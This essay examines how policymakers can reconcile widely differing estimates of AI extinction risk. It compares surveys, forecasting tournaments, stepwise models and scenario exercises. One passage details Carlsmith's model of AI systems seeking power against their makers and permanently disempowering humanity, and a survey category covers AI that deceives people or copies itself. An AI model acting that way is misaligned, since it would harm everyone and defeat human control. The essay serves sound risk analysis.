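# How policymakers should reconcile conflicting estimates of AI risk

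## Where AI risk estimates come from

An AI risk estimate is someone's probability that artificial intelligence will cause a disaster, such as human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Researchers and journalists often call it p(doom). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard procedure for arriving at one. Estimates from different groups of forecasters differ by factors of ten to several hundred.

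Estimates of AI risk reached the general public in September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), publicly agreed with Coxon and estimated the chance of AI killing all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). His estimate is about future systems. He called the risk from existing models "low" and worried about AI that may soon start to improve itself (ZMINA, *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%*, 2026).

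A few weeks later Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gave a much higher estimate. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he put the chance that AI more capable than humans will kill everyone at about 50%. Unlike Hubinger, Irving sets no date for this. He says only that human actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. (Tom Reed, writing up a podcast conversation with Irving, reports that Irving expects full superintelligence in roughly two to three years.) Someone could therefore consistently believe that AI has a 12% chance of killing everyone by 2036 and a 50% chance of doing so eventually.

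The end date of a risk estimate is easily lost. The Irish Times headline *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) apparently combines Hubinger's percentage with Coxon's "end of the decade". Applying the same 10% to the years before 2030 more than doubles the implied risk per year.

Estimates also differ in which event they cover. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. The highest estimate Scribner cites is 99.99%, from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, says 10% to 20%, and told CNN that anybody who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

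None of these statements rests on a method that someone else could repeat and check for mistakes. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that the public hears "10%" from an alignment lead and takes it for an expert estimate, when nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a track record of predicting one. The objection is correct, but leaving out the number creates a different problem. "AI could kill us all" is consistent with a belief of one in a million or one in two, and a listener can't tell which. Irving disclaims precision and uses the 50% to convey that several basic debates about AI remain open. It seems fair to treat such figures as testimony about how worried an informed person is, and as very little evidence of whether that level of worry is justified.

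*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviews 66 sources on catastrophic risks of all kinds and grades their methods. It grades individual opinion high for ease of use and very low for handling uncertainty. It also observes that the media and policymakers receive such opinions well, especially when they come from someone famous.

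### Four ways to produce an estimate

The organisers of an expert survey send the same questions to a list of people, such as everyone who published at the main AI conferences in a given year. Those who choose to reply give percentages, and the organisers usually report the median. A big survey shows how opinion is spread across a field, and repeating it shows whether opinion is moving. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report about when human-level AI will arrive rather than how dangerous it will be, lists the weaknesses of such surveys. Replies shift with the wording of the question, optimists about the field may be over-represented, and knowing how AI systems work does not give someone a track record of forecasting them. Averaging many replies cancels only the errors people make independently, and AI researchers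 probably share some errors because they read the same papers and often work for the same few companies.

The choice of average matters more here than in most surveys. Suppose five people answer 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The median, the middle answer, is 1%. The mean, the sum divided by five, is 12.3%, and four-fifths of it comes from one person. The median describes a typical respondent, while the mean also reflects how high the highest answers are and is the figure you would use to calculate expected deaths if every respondent deserved equal weight.

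A forecasting tournament adds incentives and, where possible, marks. Participants give probabilities for many questions and the organisers score them once the answers are in, commonly with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared gap between the forecast and the result:

(p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

Someone who gave 80% to an event that then happened scores 0.04, while someone who gave 50% scores 0.25, which is worse. Because the score squares the gap between forecast and outcome, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they really hold. The Good Judgment Project, a large research tournament, used scores of this kind to identify superforecasters, generalists who were consistently more accurate than others and could beat domain experts and intelligence professionals.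 The superforecasters' advantage shrank a good deal on questions more than a year ahead, according to Beard and colleagues.

The tournament that matters most for AI risk ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts on AI or other threats. Its questions covered AI catastrophe, defined as an event attributed to AI in which more than 10% of people alive die within five years, and AI extinction, defined as AI reducing the human population below 5,000. Forecasts for 2100 can't be scored yet, and if extinction happened, nobody would be around to score them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* therefore checks forecasts on 38 shorter-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

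*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes reciprocal scoring as a way to score forecasts without waiting for the outcome. Organisers randomly split proven forecasters into two teams and ask each to predict the other's median answer, which gives feedback within days. If the other team is working hard to find the truth, the best guess at its answer is one's own best guess at the truth, so honest effort should produce the best score. But two teams with the same blind spot can score well while both are wrong. Karger and colleagues treat the method as a "silver standard" and would trust it only where it demonstrably reduces noise or bias, or helps predict outcomes that can be checked.

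A quantitative model breaks the disaster into steps and puts a number on each. The numbers are conditional probabilities: the chance of one thing given that another has already happened. To take invented figures, suppose there is an 80% chance that someone builds very capable AI this century. If someone does, there is a 50% chance that it pursues goals its makers did not intend; if it does, a 40% chance that people fail to regain control; and if they fail, a 25% chance that humanity dies out. The risk along this path is

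0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.04, or 4%.

Fault trees, which come from safety engineering, extend the idea with "and" and "or" branches, so that several paths can lead to the same failure. Other models replace each figure with a range, draw from the ranges thousands of times, and produce a spread of results. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates argues that the mean of such a spread is misleading when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

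People quoting a model's risk estimate can easily leave out the condition it depends on. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* gives about a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation) through loss of control over AI, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI, arrives by 2070. For a reader who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by then, the estimate for that route is about 3%.

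Less obviously, as Beard and colleagues point out, multiplying medians can give a different result from taking the median of each person's overall estimate. Suppose three people put the chance that superintelligence arrives at 90%, 50% and 10%, and the chance of extinction if it does at 1%, 50% and 90%, respectively. Multiplying the two medians gives 25%. But the three people's overall risk estimates are 0.9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%.

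Risk models often depend on subjective inputs, even though their arithmetic looks objective. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the chance that research on modified influenza viruses would start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, in which a laboratory infection is followed by a failure of containment, but their results differed by a factor of more than ten million. The inputs for AI are even more speculative. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the risk into four components and describes its entries as "rough numerical guesses", loosely based on public statements by well-known people. A policymaker who treats that model and those statements as separate estimates is partly counting the same opinions twice.

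A scenario exercise usually produces no probability. Its writers start from the present and repeatedly ask what companies, governments and AI systems would plausibly do next, as in the well-known *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. In a wargame, players make those choices as the story unfolds. The result shows how one event could lead to another and where somebody might have stepped in, but not how likely the story is. Each added event makes the story more vivid but less probable, which can mislead intuition. One could in principle get a probability by imagining every possible scenario and estimating what share end in extinction. Beard and colleagues list that technique but found no good use of it. Sarma and colleagues would instead treat forecasts like scenarios, on the grounds that defence planners prepare for plausible and serious contingencies without first agreeing on the odds.

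### What the probabilities mean

The probability of some dangers can be estimated from how often they have occurred. Asteroids, for example, have hit the Earth often enough to leave a record of impacts that researchers can count. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* observes that the worst catastrophes have never happened, so their probability can't be estimated this way. A probability of human extinction from AI is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly a person expects the event given what that person knows. Two people can hold different degrees of belief without either having made an arithmetic error, though they should still give each other their reasons.

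Degrees of belief are often easier to update when expressed as odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A risk of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and a risk of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. By Bayes' rule, a person multiplies their existing odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the danger is real than if it isn't. If a finding has a ratio of 5, someone at 1% moves to odds of 5 to 99, or just under 5%, and someone at 50% moves to odds of 5 to 1, or 83%. Both have responded correctly to the same finding, but their estimates are still far apart. Where evidence is scarce, as it is for AI extinction, estimates depend heavily on the starting point.

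A single percentage can hide the difference between randomness and ignorance. If an ordinary die has one red face, the chance of rolling red is one in six, and the only uncertainty is the randomness of the throw. If three faces are covered and the other three are one red and two white, the chance of red is between one in six (if all the covered faces are white) and four in six (if all are red). A person who must give one number might choose the midpoint, about 42%. That number mixes the randomness of the throw with ignorance about the die, and uncovering a face would reduce only the ignorance. Some theorists prefer to report both ends of the range, as Belief and Plausibility. *A belief-based evolutionarily stable strategy* (2014) treats the gap between them as a measure of ignorance.

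Irving's 50% seems to express uncertainty about the risk, as do many of the figures that circulate inside AI companies. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand there for enormous uncertainty. Outsiders interpret the same 10% as they would an aircraft's failure rate.

### Comparing the methods, and what depends on them

Estimates from these methods are hard to compare because they often address different questions. A survey may report AI researchers' views on "extinction or similar" with no date, a tournament may report paid generalists' forecasts of whether the population will fall below 5,000 by 2100, and a model may reflect its builder's views on loss of control if a certain technology arrives. The people producing the estimates also disagree about what counts as evidence. A superforecaster tends to start with a reference class,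 a set of past cases that supplies a starting frequency, and ask how often new technologies have killed a tenth of humanity. Someone who models AI escaping control may consider that history nearly irrelevant. Past accuracy would normally settle the matter, but no method has a scored record on whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The methods also overlap, since every source on AI in the review by Beard and colleagues relied at least partly on someone's subjective opinion.

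Policymakers need to consider risk estimates because some of their choices make sense at one level of risk and not at another. They have to decide how much testing to require before a company releases a model, and how much to spend preparing for an attack or accident that AI makes possible. They may also have to decide whether to ban some systems, as Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed for superintelligence. Testing rules cost comparatively little and could be worth having even if the risk is fairly low. A ban would give up large benefits, so its supporters have to believe either that the risk is higher or that extinction would be exceptionally bad.

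The simplest way to use a probability in such a choice is multiplication. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, reasons that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, one-thousandth of the world's population. This calculation uses the change in the risk rather than its level, but the level limits how large the change can be. A cut of a tenth of a percentage point would remove one part in five hundred of a 50% risk but all of a 0.1% risk, which hardly any measure could do.

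A forecast of the level of risk alone doesn't show how much a particular law would change it. Sarma and colleagues think this is one reason officials have made so little use of forecasts. They recommend conditional forecasts instead, in which people estimate the outcome with and without a given policy.

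## What surveys and forecasting tournaments found

The best evidence that informed people disagree about the same question comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025), which organised it, counts 89 of the participants as superforecasters and 80 as experts. Some of the experts worked on AI, others on nuclear or biological threats, and about fifteen on extinction risks in general.

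### Superforecasters and experts in 2022

Participants first made their forecasts alone. In the second stage, superforecasters teamed up with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. The organisers then formed mixed teams, and in the fourth stage each team read another team's forecasts and reasoning before its members entered their final numbers. Many of the 59 questions were about events only a few years away. Forecasting closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

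The organisers offered money for forecasting well and for persuading others. For the long-run questions, they used reciprocal scoring. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants who were good at predicting each other's answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This is weak evidence that the lower probabilities are right. Those participants may have better judgement in general, but people with typical views can also guess the typical answer easily.

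The median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38% chance of human extinction from AI. The median AI expert gave 12% and 3%, almost six times as high for catastrophe and about eight times as high for extinction. Superforecasters and experts differed by more percentage points on AI than on any other topic, and they were closest on nuclear war. For catastrophes from all causes together, the superforecasters' median was 9% and the experts' was 20%, just over twice as high.

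The tournament had few AI experts, so the size of the gap is uncertain. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) quotes the extinction medians with 95% confidence intervals, which indicate how far each median might move with a different sample of similar people. The interval is 0.10% to 0.75% for superforecasters and 0.49% to 10% for AI experts. The experts' true median could therefore be about the same as the superforecasters' or close to a hundred times higher, though either extreme would require both samples to be unrepresentative by chance.

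Experts on nuclear weapons and pathogens, who presumably know less about AI than the AI experts do, gave AI extinction a median probability of 2%. That is closer to the AI experts' estimate than to the superforecasters'. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to do so for nuclear weapons and pathogens. Something besides knowledge of AI therefore seems to account for part of the gap between AI experts and superforecasters.

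One possible explanation is how the experts were recruited. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The movement tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long treated preventing extinction from AI as a priority. In addition, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, so the final expert median comes from people with an unusually strong interest in the subject. The experts may still be right, since people may join such a movement because they find its arguments about AI convincing. But the tournament's "AI experts" can't be treated as representative of AI researchers in general.

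The organisers had hoped that months of paid argument would bring participants' views closer together, but few people changed their minds, even among the most active. The disagreement may be deep, but the format may also have been bad at resolving it. Participants later complained that they argued in comment threads with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and that a reply could take more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the details. One superforecaster would have preferred to spend the time on a few central questions instead of dozens, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people it had picked because they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

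Superforecasters and experts agreed much more about how to allocate resources than about probabilities. The organisers asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to avoid extinction risks, and how they would assign 100 new researchers. Both groups gave AI the largest share of each. When asked how to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these risks, superforecasters put nuclear risk first by the end of the tournament. They apparently thought that work on AI risk was underfunded at current spending levels, even though they considered AI about half as likely as nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe by 2100. The sixfold disagreement between the groups about the probability therefore made little difference to where they would direct additional money, though it might make a large difference to whether a government should ban something.

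### Experts in 2026

The institute now runs a standing survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which was launched in a paper of the same name. The panel has 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy. The institute questions them roughly once a month, often alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and asked about AI catastrophe, using the same threshold as the tournament.

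The organisers asked for the probability under different assumptions about AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers:

| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 |
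|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute's headline finding, that rapid progress multiplies the risk by about five, is correct for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the factor is more than twelve. Experts also attribute about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid scenario, compared with roughly 30% in the slow one.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the median expert, given no specific scenario, estimated 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. These figures reflect the experts' own views of how fast AI will improve, which have been cautious. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) notes that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company heads' claims about imminent superintelligence. A policymaker who thinks rapid progress is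 more likely than the panel does should start from a number nearer 10% than 5%, even if they agree with the experts on everything else. Superforecasters' estimates also depend on progress. In 2022, they more than quadrupled their probability of extinction from AI when they assumed that AI would reach roughly human level by 2070.

The institute recruited different people for the newer panel, so the gap between its 5% and the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022 doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The 2022 experts came heavily from a community that was already concerned about AI, while the newer panel includes economists and policy specialists. That change could easily explain by itself why the 5% falls between the two 2022 estimates, at about two and a half times the superforecasters' figure and two-fifths of the experts'.

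There is only indirect evidence on whether superforecasters still give much lower probabilities than experts, because the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the ninth wave gives median catastrophe estimates for experts only. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute's report on an earlier wave, found that the two groups tended to forecast similar levels of progress. Where they differed, experts usually expected more. But people who expect the same progress can still disagree about what it leads to. In 2022, the participants most and least worried about AI agreed to a surprising extent on 45 shorter-run indicators, while their estimates of extinction were far apart. Policymakers therefore shouldn't assume that the 2022 gap has closed.

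In the written reasoning behind the 2026 forecasts, forecasters disagreed about whether an AI disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity. Some thought it wouldn't, because smaller disasters would first push governments into protective measures. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Forecasters who gave a low probability because they expected governments to respond were assuming that response, so a government that cites their forecasts as a reason not to respond removes an assumption the forecasts depend on.

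In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute also started publishing forecasts by AI models. On 10 September, the median forecast of four leading models for AI catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. For 2050, the individual forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). The institute argues that these forecasts should be taken seriously because a model matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July. But the benchmark can only score questions whose answers have since become known. The models have also learned from human writing that very likely includes earlier estimates of AI risk, so it would be a mistake to treat their forecasts as four independent opinions.

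### Disasters well short of extinction

Forecasters give much higher probabilities for smaller disasters. In the ninth wave, respondents also estimated the probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes at least $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Most forecasters who explained how it might happen pointed to errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or to cyberattacks.

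Superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than experts here, so a general reluctance to believe that AI will cause harm can't explain their low estimates in 2022. They doubted that the harm would grow large enough to kill hundreds of millions of people. Similarly, with no scenario specified, the experts in 2026 consider the smaller event about thirty times as likely as AI catastrophe by 2050.

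The threshold matters even more for the figures in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026), which are among the most alarming of the year. The paper reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing each other's answers and reasons. In late 2025, 272 experts estimated how severe the harm from each of 24 categories of AI risk would be over the next five years. For 18 of the 24, their average probability of a catastrophic outcome was 10% or more if governments and organisations carried on as they were.

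"Catastrophic" here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The tournament required about 800 times as many deaths, whereas here an outcome could qualify without killing anybody. That is why the list of catastrophic risks can include false information, which averaged 12.8%. The highest figures were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities (AI systems able to deceive people, design weapons or copy themselves, for example) and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues note that the tournament's estimates for 2030, which used the stricter definition, were only 0.01% to 0.35%.

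The looser definition probably explains only part of the difference. Experts and superforecasters on the institute's panel put the chance that AI failure or misuse of any kind would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031 at no more than one in four. The Delphi experts gave nearly as high a chance for dangerous capabilities alone, even though their threshold for deaths was far higher and their financial threshold was the same. Counting intangible harms raises the Delphi estimate, and using means, where the institute reports medians, probably does too. The Delphi experts also rated only the categories in which they had expertise, and specialists may take a danger more seriously than others do.

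Nor can anyone add the 18 categories together. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85, or 85%.

But the categories overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon would count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The risks are also likely to rise and fall together. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the combined probability, and they warn readers not to infer that it is high.

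The study's second set of estimates, which is more useful to policymakers, assumes that governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The averages for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks then both fall to 12%. The average for AI systems that pursue the wrong goals falls by eight percentage points to 9%. Every category stays at 5% or above. These experts evidently think that moderate measures could remove nearly half of some of the largest risks. The study didn't specify the measures, to avoid tying answers to one package, so each expert may have imagined something different. The estimates therefore support taking action, but they can't be used to choose between specific laws.

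### AI researchers at large

The figure journalists and campaigners quote most often, a 5% chance of something like human extinction, comes from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023 the group wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part. The group asked them to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

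Grace and colleagues report that respondents gave the extremely bad outcome a median probability of 5% and a mean of 9%. Some 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%. Although 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, almost half of that group gave the extremely bad outcome at least 5%. The question had no end date, so the 5% median isn't directly comparable to forecasts for 2100.

Each respondent also answered one of three questions about the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5% when the stated cause was AI advances in general, 5% when the question added a limit of a hundred years, and 10% when the stated cause was human inability to control AI, even though that is only one way AI advances could lead to such an outcome.

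The median for extremely bad outcomes was also 5% in 2016 and 2022. Other estimates have varied more. Grace and colleagues cite a separate 2019 survey in which 524 authors from two of the same conferences had a median of 2%. The mean in their own survey fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, while respondents brought forward their forecasts of high-level machine intelligence by thirteen years. Expecting powerful AI sooner evidently didn't make these researchers more pessimistic about its effects.

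About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted didn't take part, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. Grace, in *FAQ*, argues that this can't explain the 5% median. The invitation said only that the survey was about the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. This is strong evidence that campaigners didn't produce the result, but it also makes the 5% less impressive as a forecast, because people who had barely considered the subject gave the same median as everyone else. Many of them may have meant "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Grace recommends treating the answers as rough estimates that call for more careful work.

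AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In October 2025 Grace said the results were coming soon, but they don't appear to have been published since. Manifold's market *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* was still open in May 2026, when traders gave a 69% chance that the survey's next median would be above 5%.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers which rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Only 35% chose something slower than the current speed, and 39% chose something faster. The two surveys asked different questions of different samples, so opinion may have changed less than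 it appears.

A much larger survey seems to contradict these findings. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers the open-ended question "What worries you most about AI?" In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam sorted 3,718 answers by hand and answered the title's question with "our survey suggests not". Only 3.4% of answers mentioned existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Another 4.0% of answers concerned the alignment and control of AI, and 1.0% concerned the disempowerment of humans, so a generous count of existential and related worries would be about 8%.

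Karanam's conclusion doesn't follow from the question. People can think that AI has a 5% chance of wiping out humanity and still name misinformation as their main worry, because misinformation is already happening. The AI Impacts respondents gave similar answers. Of eleven possible problems, the spread of false information concerned the most respondents, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Most of the same sample also gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. The London survey is good evidence that extinction isn't most AI researchers' main concern, and a minister who wants their support might do well to start with misuse. But the survey contains no estimate of how likely extinction is. Its response rate was also only 4%, according to Grace, who runs the competing survey.

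People who work on AI safety give far higher numbers. Before a private summit on existential risk in February 2026, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25%, the mean 34%, and the range 5% to 95%. Nine people gave 70% or more. The question wasn't limited to AI, and at least one respondent attributed much of their estimate to nuclear war. Several thought disempowerment was much more likely than extinction, including one who put extinction below 10%.

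The organisers described the attendees as leaders and key thinkers in AI safety. Most had already decided that the danger justified devoting a career to it, and one attendee objected that the guest list covered perhaps 30% of serious thinking on the subject. This makes the poll a weak guide to how dangerous AI is. The attendees have thought about the question more than almost anyone, but people who came to the opposite conclusion mostly went to work on something else. The 25% figure is still worth knowing because it shows what these people believe when they advise governments and charities.

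### The estimates in one place

The estimates below are medians unless the table says otherwise, in order of when people gave them.

| Who answered, and when | Event | By | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament, June–October 2022 | AI catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% |
| | AI extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament, June–October 2022 | AI catastrophe | 2100 | 12% |
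| | AI extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| 2,778 AI authors (Grace and colleagues), October 2023 | Extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if high-level machine intelligence exists | No date | 5% (mean 9%) |
| 272 experts (Saeri and colleagues), late 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm, without new safeguards | 2030 | Mean of 10% or more for each of 18 risks out of 24 |
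| 59 people at an AI safety summit, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 25% (mean 34%) |
| Expert panel, ninth wave (Forecasting Research Institute), May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe, if progress to 2030 is slow | 2100 | 2% |
| | AI catastrophe, if progress to 2030 is rapid | 2100 | 10% |
| | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage from AI | 2050 | 62% |
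| Superforecasters, ninth wave, May–June 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage from AI | 2050 | 70% |
| Expert panel, no scenario (Forecasting Research Institute), May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe | 2100 | 5% |
| Four AI models (Forecasting Research Institute), September 2026 | AI catastrophe | 2100 | 12.3% |

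## What quantitative models and scenario exercises found

Surveys and tournaments collect people's conclusions, while a quantitative model also records the judgements behind its conclusion. Readers who disagree with the model's final estimate can therefore see which step they disagree with.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known stepwise model of AI risk is in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, to estimate the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He worries about systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans and understand what they could do with power over people.

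Each probability below assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. The last column gives the median estimates of the superforecasters who reviewed the report in 2023.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% |
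| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% | 25% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

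Carlsmith's total is therefore

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

He would add a percentage point or two for disasters that skip one of the steps.

He puts step 2 at no more than 80% because collections of narrow tools might do much of the work that seems to need a planning system. He gives step 3 only 40%, partly because ordinary testing should expose many faulty systems before anyone deploys them. He also sees a big difference between steps 4 and 5. A trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, and governments might respond to such a disaster by banning the systems responsible.

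In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that raised his estimate to more than 10%. The note gives only the new total, so a reader can't tell which step changed.

Small shifts in the same direction at every step change the total a lot. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five steps gives 12%, and subtracting ten from each gives 1.8%, a nearly sevenfold range. Yet hardly anyone could say with confidence whether step 3 deserves 30% or 50%. Carlsmith's own low and high figures give totals of about 1% and about 40%. He admits that even his central estimate varies between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and the considerations he has in mind.

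Open Philanthropy also asked outsiders to review the report, and twelve of them gave an overall probability. The lowest was 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad. The highest was more than 77%, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned for many years that AI could cause human extinction. The median was just under 3%.

The reviewers' figures for individual steps are more informative than their totals, which can hide disagreement. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both arrived at a total of 2%. Wallace gave the systems only a 10% chance of being feasible by 2070, but thought trillion-dollar damage was 95% likely if the first three steps held. The engineer's figures were 90% for feasibility and 10% for the damage. If both learned that such systems were about to arrive and changed nothing else, Wallace's total would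 rise to 17% and the engineer's to 2.5%.

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith for the first three steps, meaning they thought it more likely that people would build dangerous systems and that safe ones would be much harder to make. But they were more optimistic about what would happen next, because they expected people to contain the damage. They also gave only 40% to step 6, which Carlsmith considers largely an ethical question because it depends on how good or bad a future run by AI systems would be. A forecasting record is little help in answering that question, and a government that considers permanent loss of human control unacceptable can set step 6 to 100%.

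### Whether splitting a claim into steps biases the answer

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance of passing each. Multiplying these gives 0.5⁶, or about 2%. After Trump passed the first four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while the prediction-market estimate was 74%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this pattern the multiple-stage fallacy and identifies three errors that tend to produce it.

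The first mistake is failing to update enough on the earlier steps. Someone who imagines Trump winning four stages may still picture the weak candidate they started with, even though a candidate who had won all four would be strong. The second is forgetting that events can reach the same outcome by another route. The third is being reluctant to give high probabilities. If the right probability for each of ten steps is 95%, the probability of all ten is about 60%. A forecaster who cautiously says 85% for each step gets about 20%, and adding more steps would lower the result further.

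Soares applies the objection to AI in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Carlsmith's appendix compresses his argument into three steps with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Soares assigns the same steps 85%, 95% and 95%, for a combined probability of 77%. He suspects this is still too low because he has not fully corrected for the fallacy.

Defenders of the method reply that some outcomes do require many things to happen. Yudkowsky had singled out Jeff Kaufman's stepwise estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), but Kaufman says his figures already assumed success at the earlier steps. He wants to see more cases of people using the method, and whether it helped them, before anyone calls it a fallacy. Another commenter recalled that top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project used it all the time. Carlsmith points out that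 an argument with very few steps can hide how many things it assumes. His three-step version also comes to about 5%, but he deliberately made the versions agree, so their agreement is little evidence that the number of steps doesn't matter.

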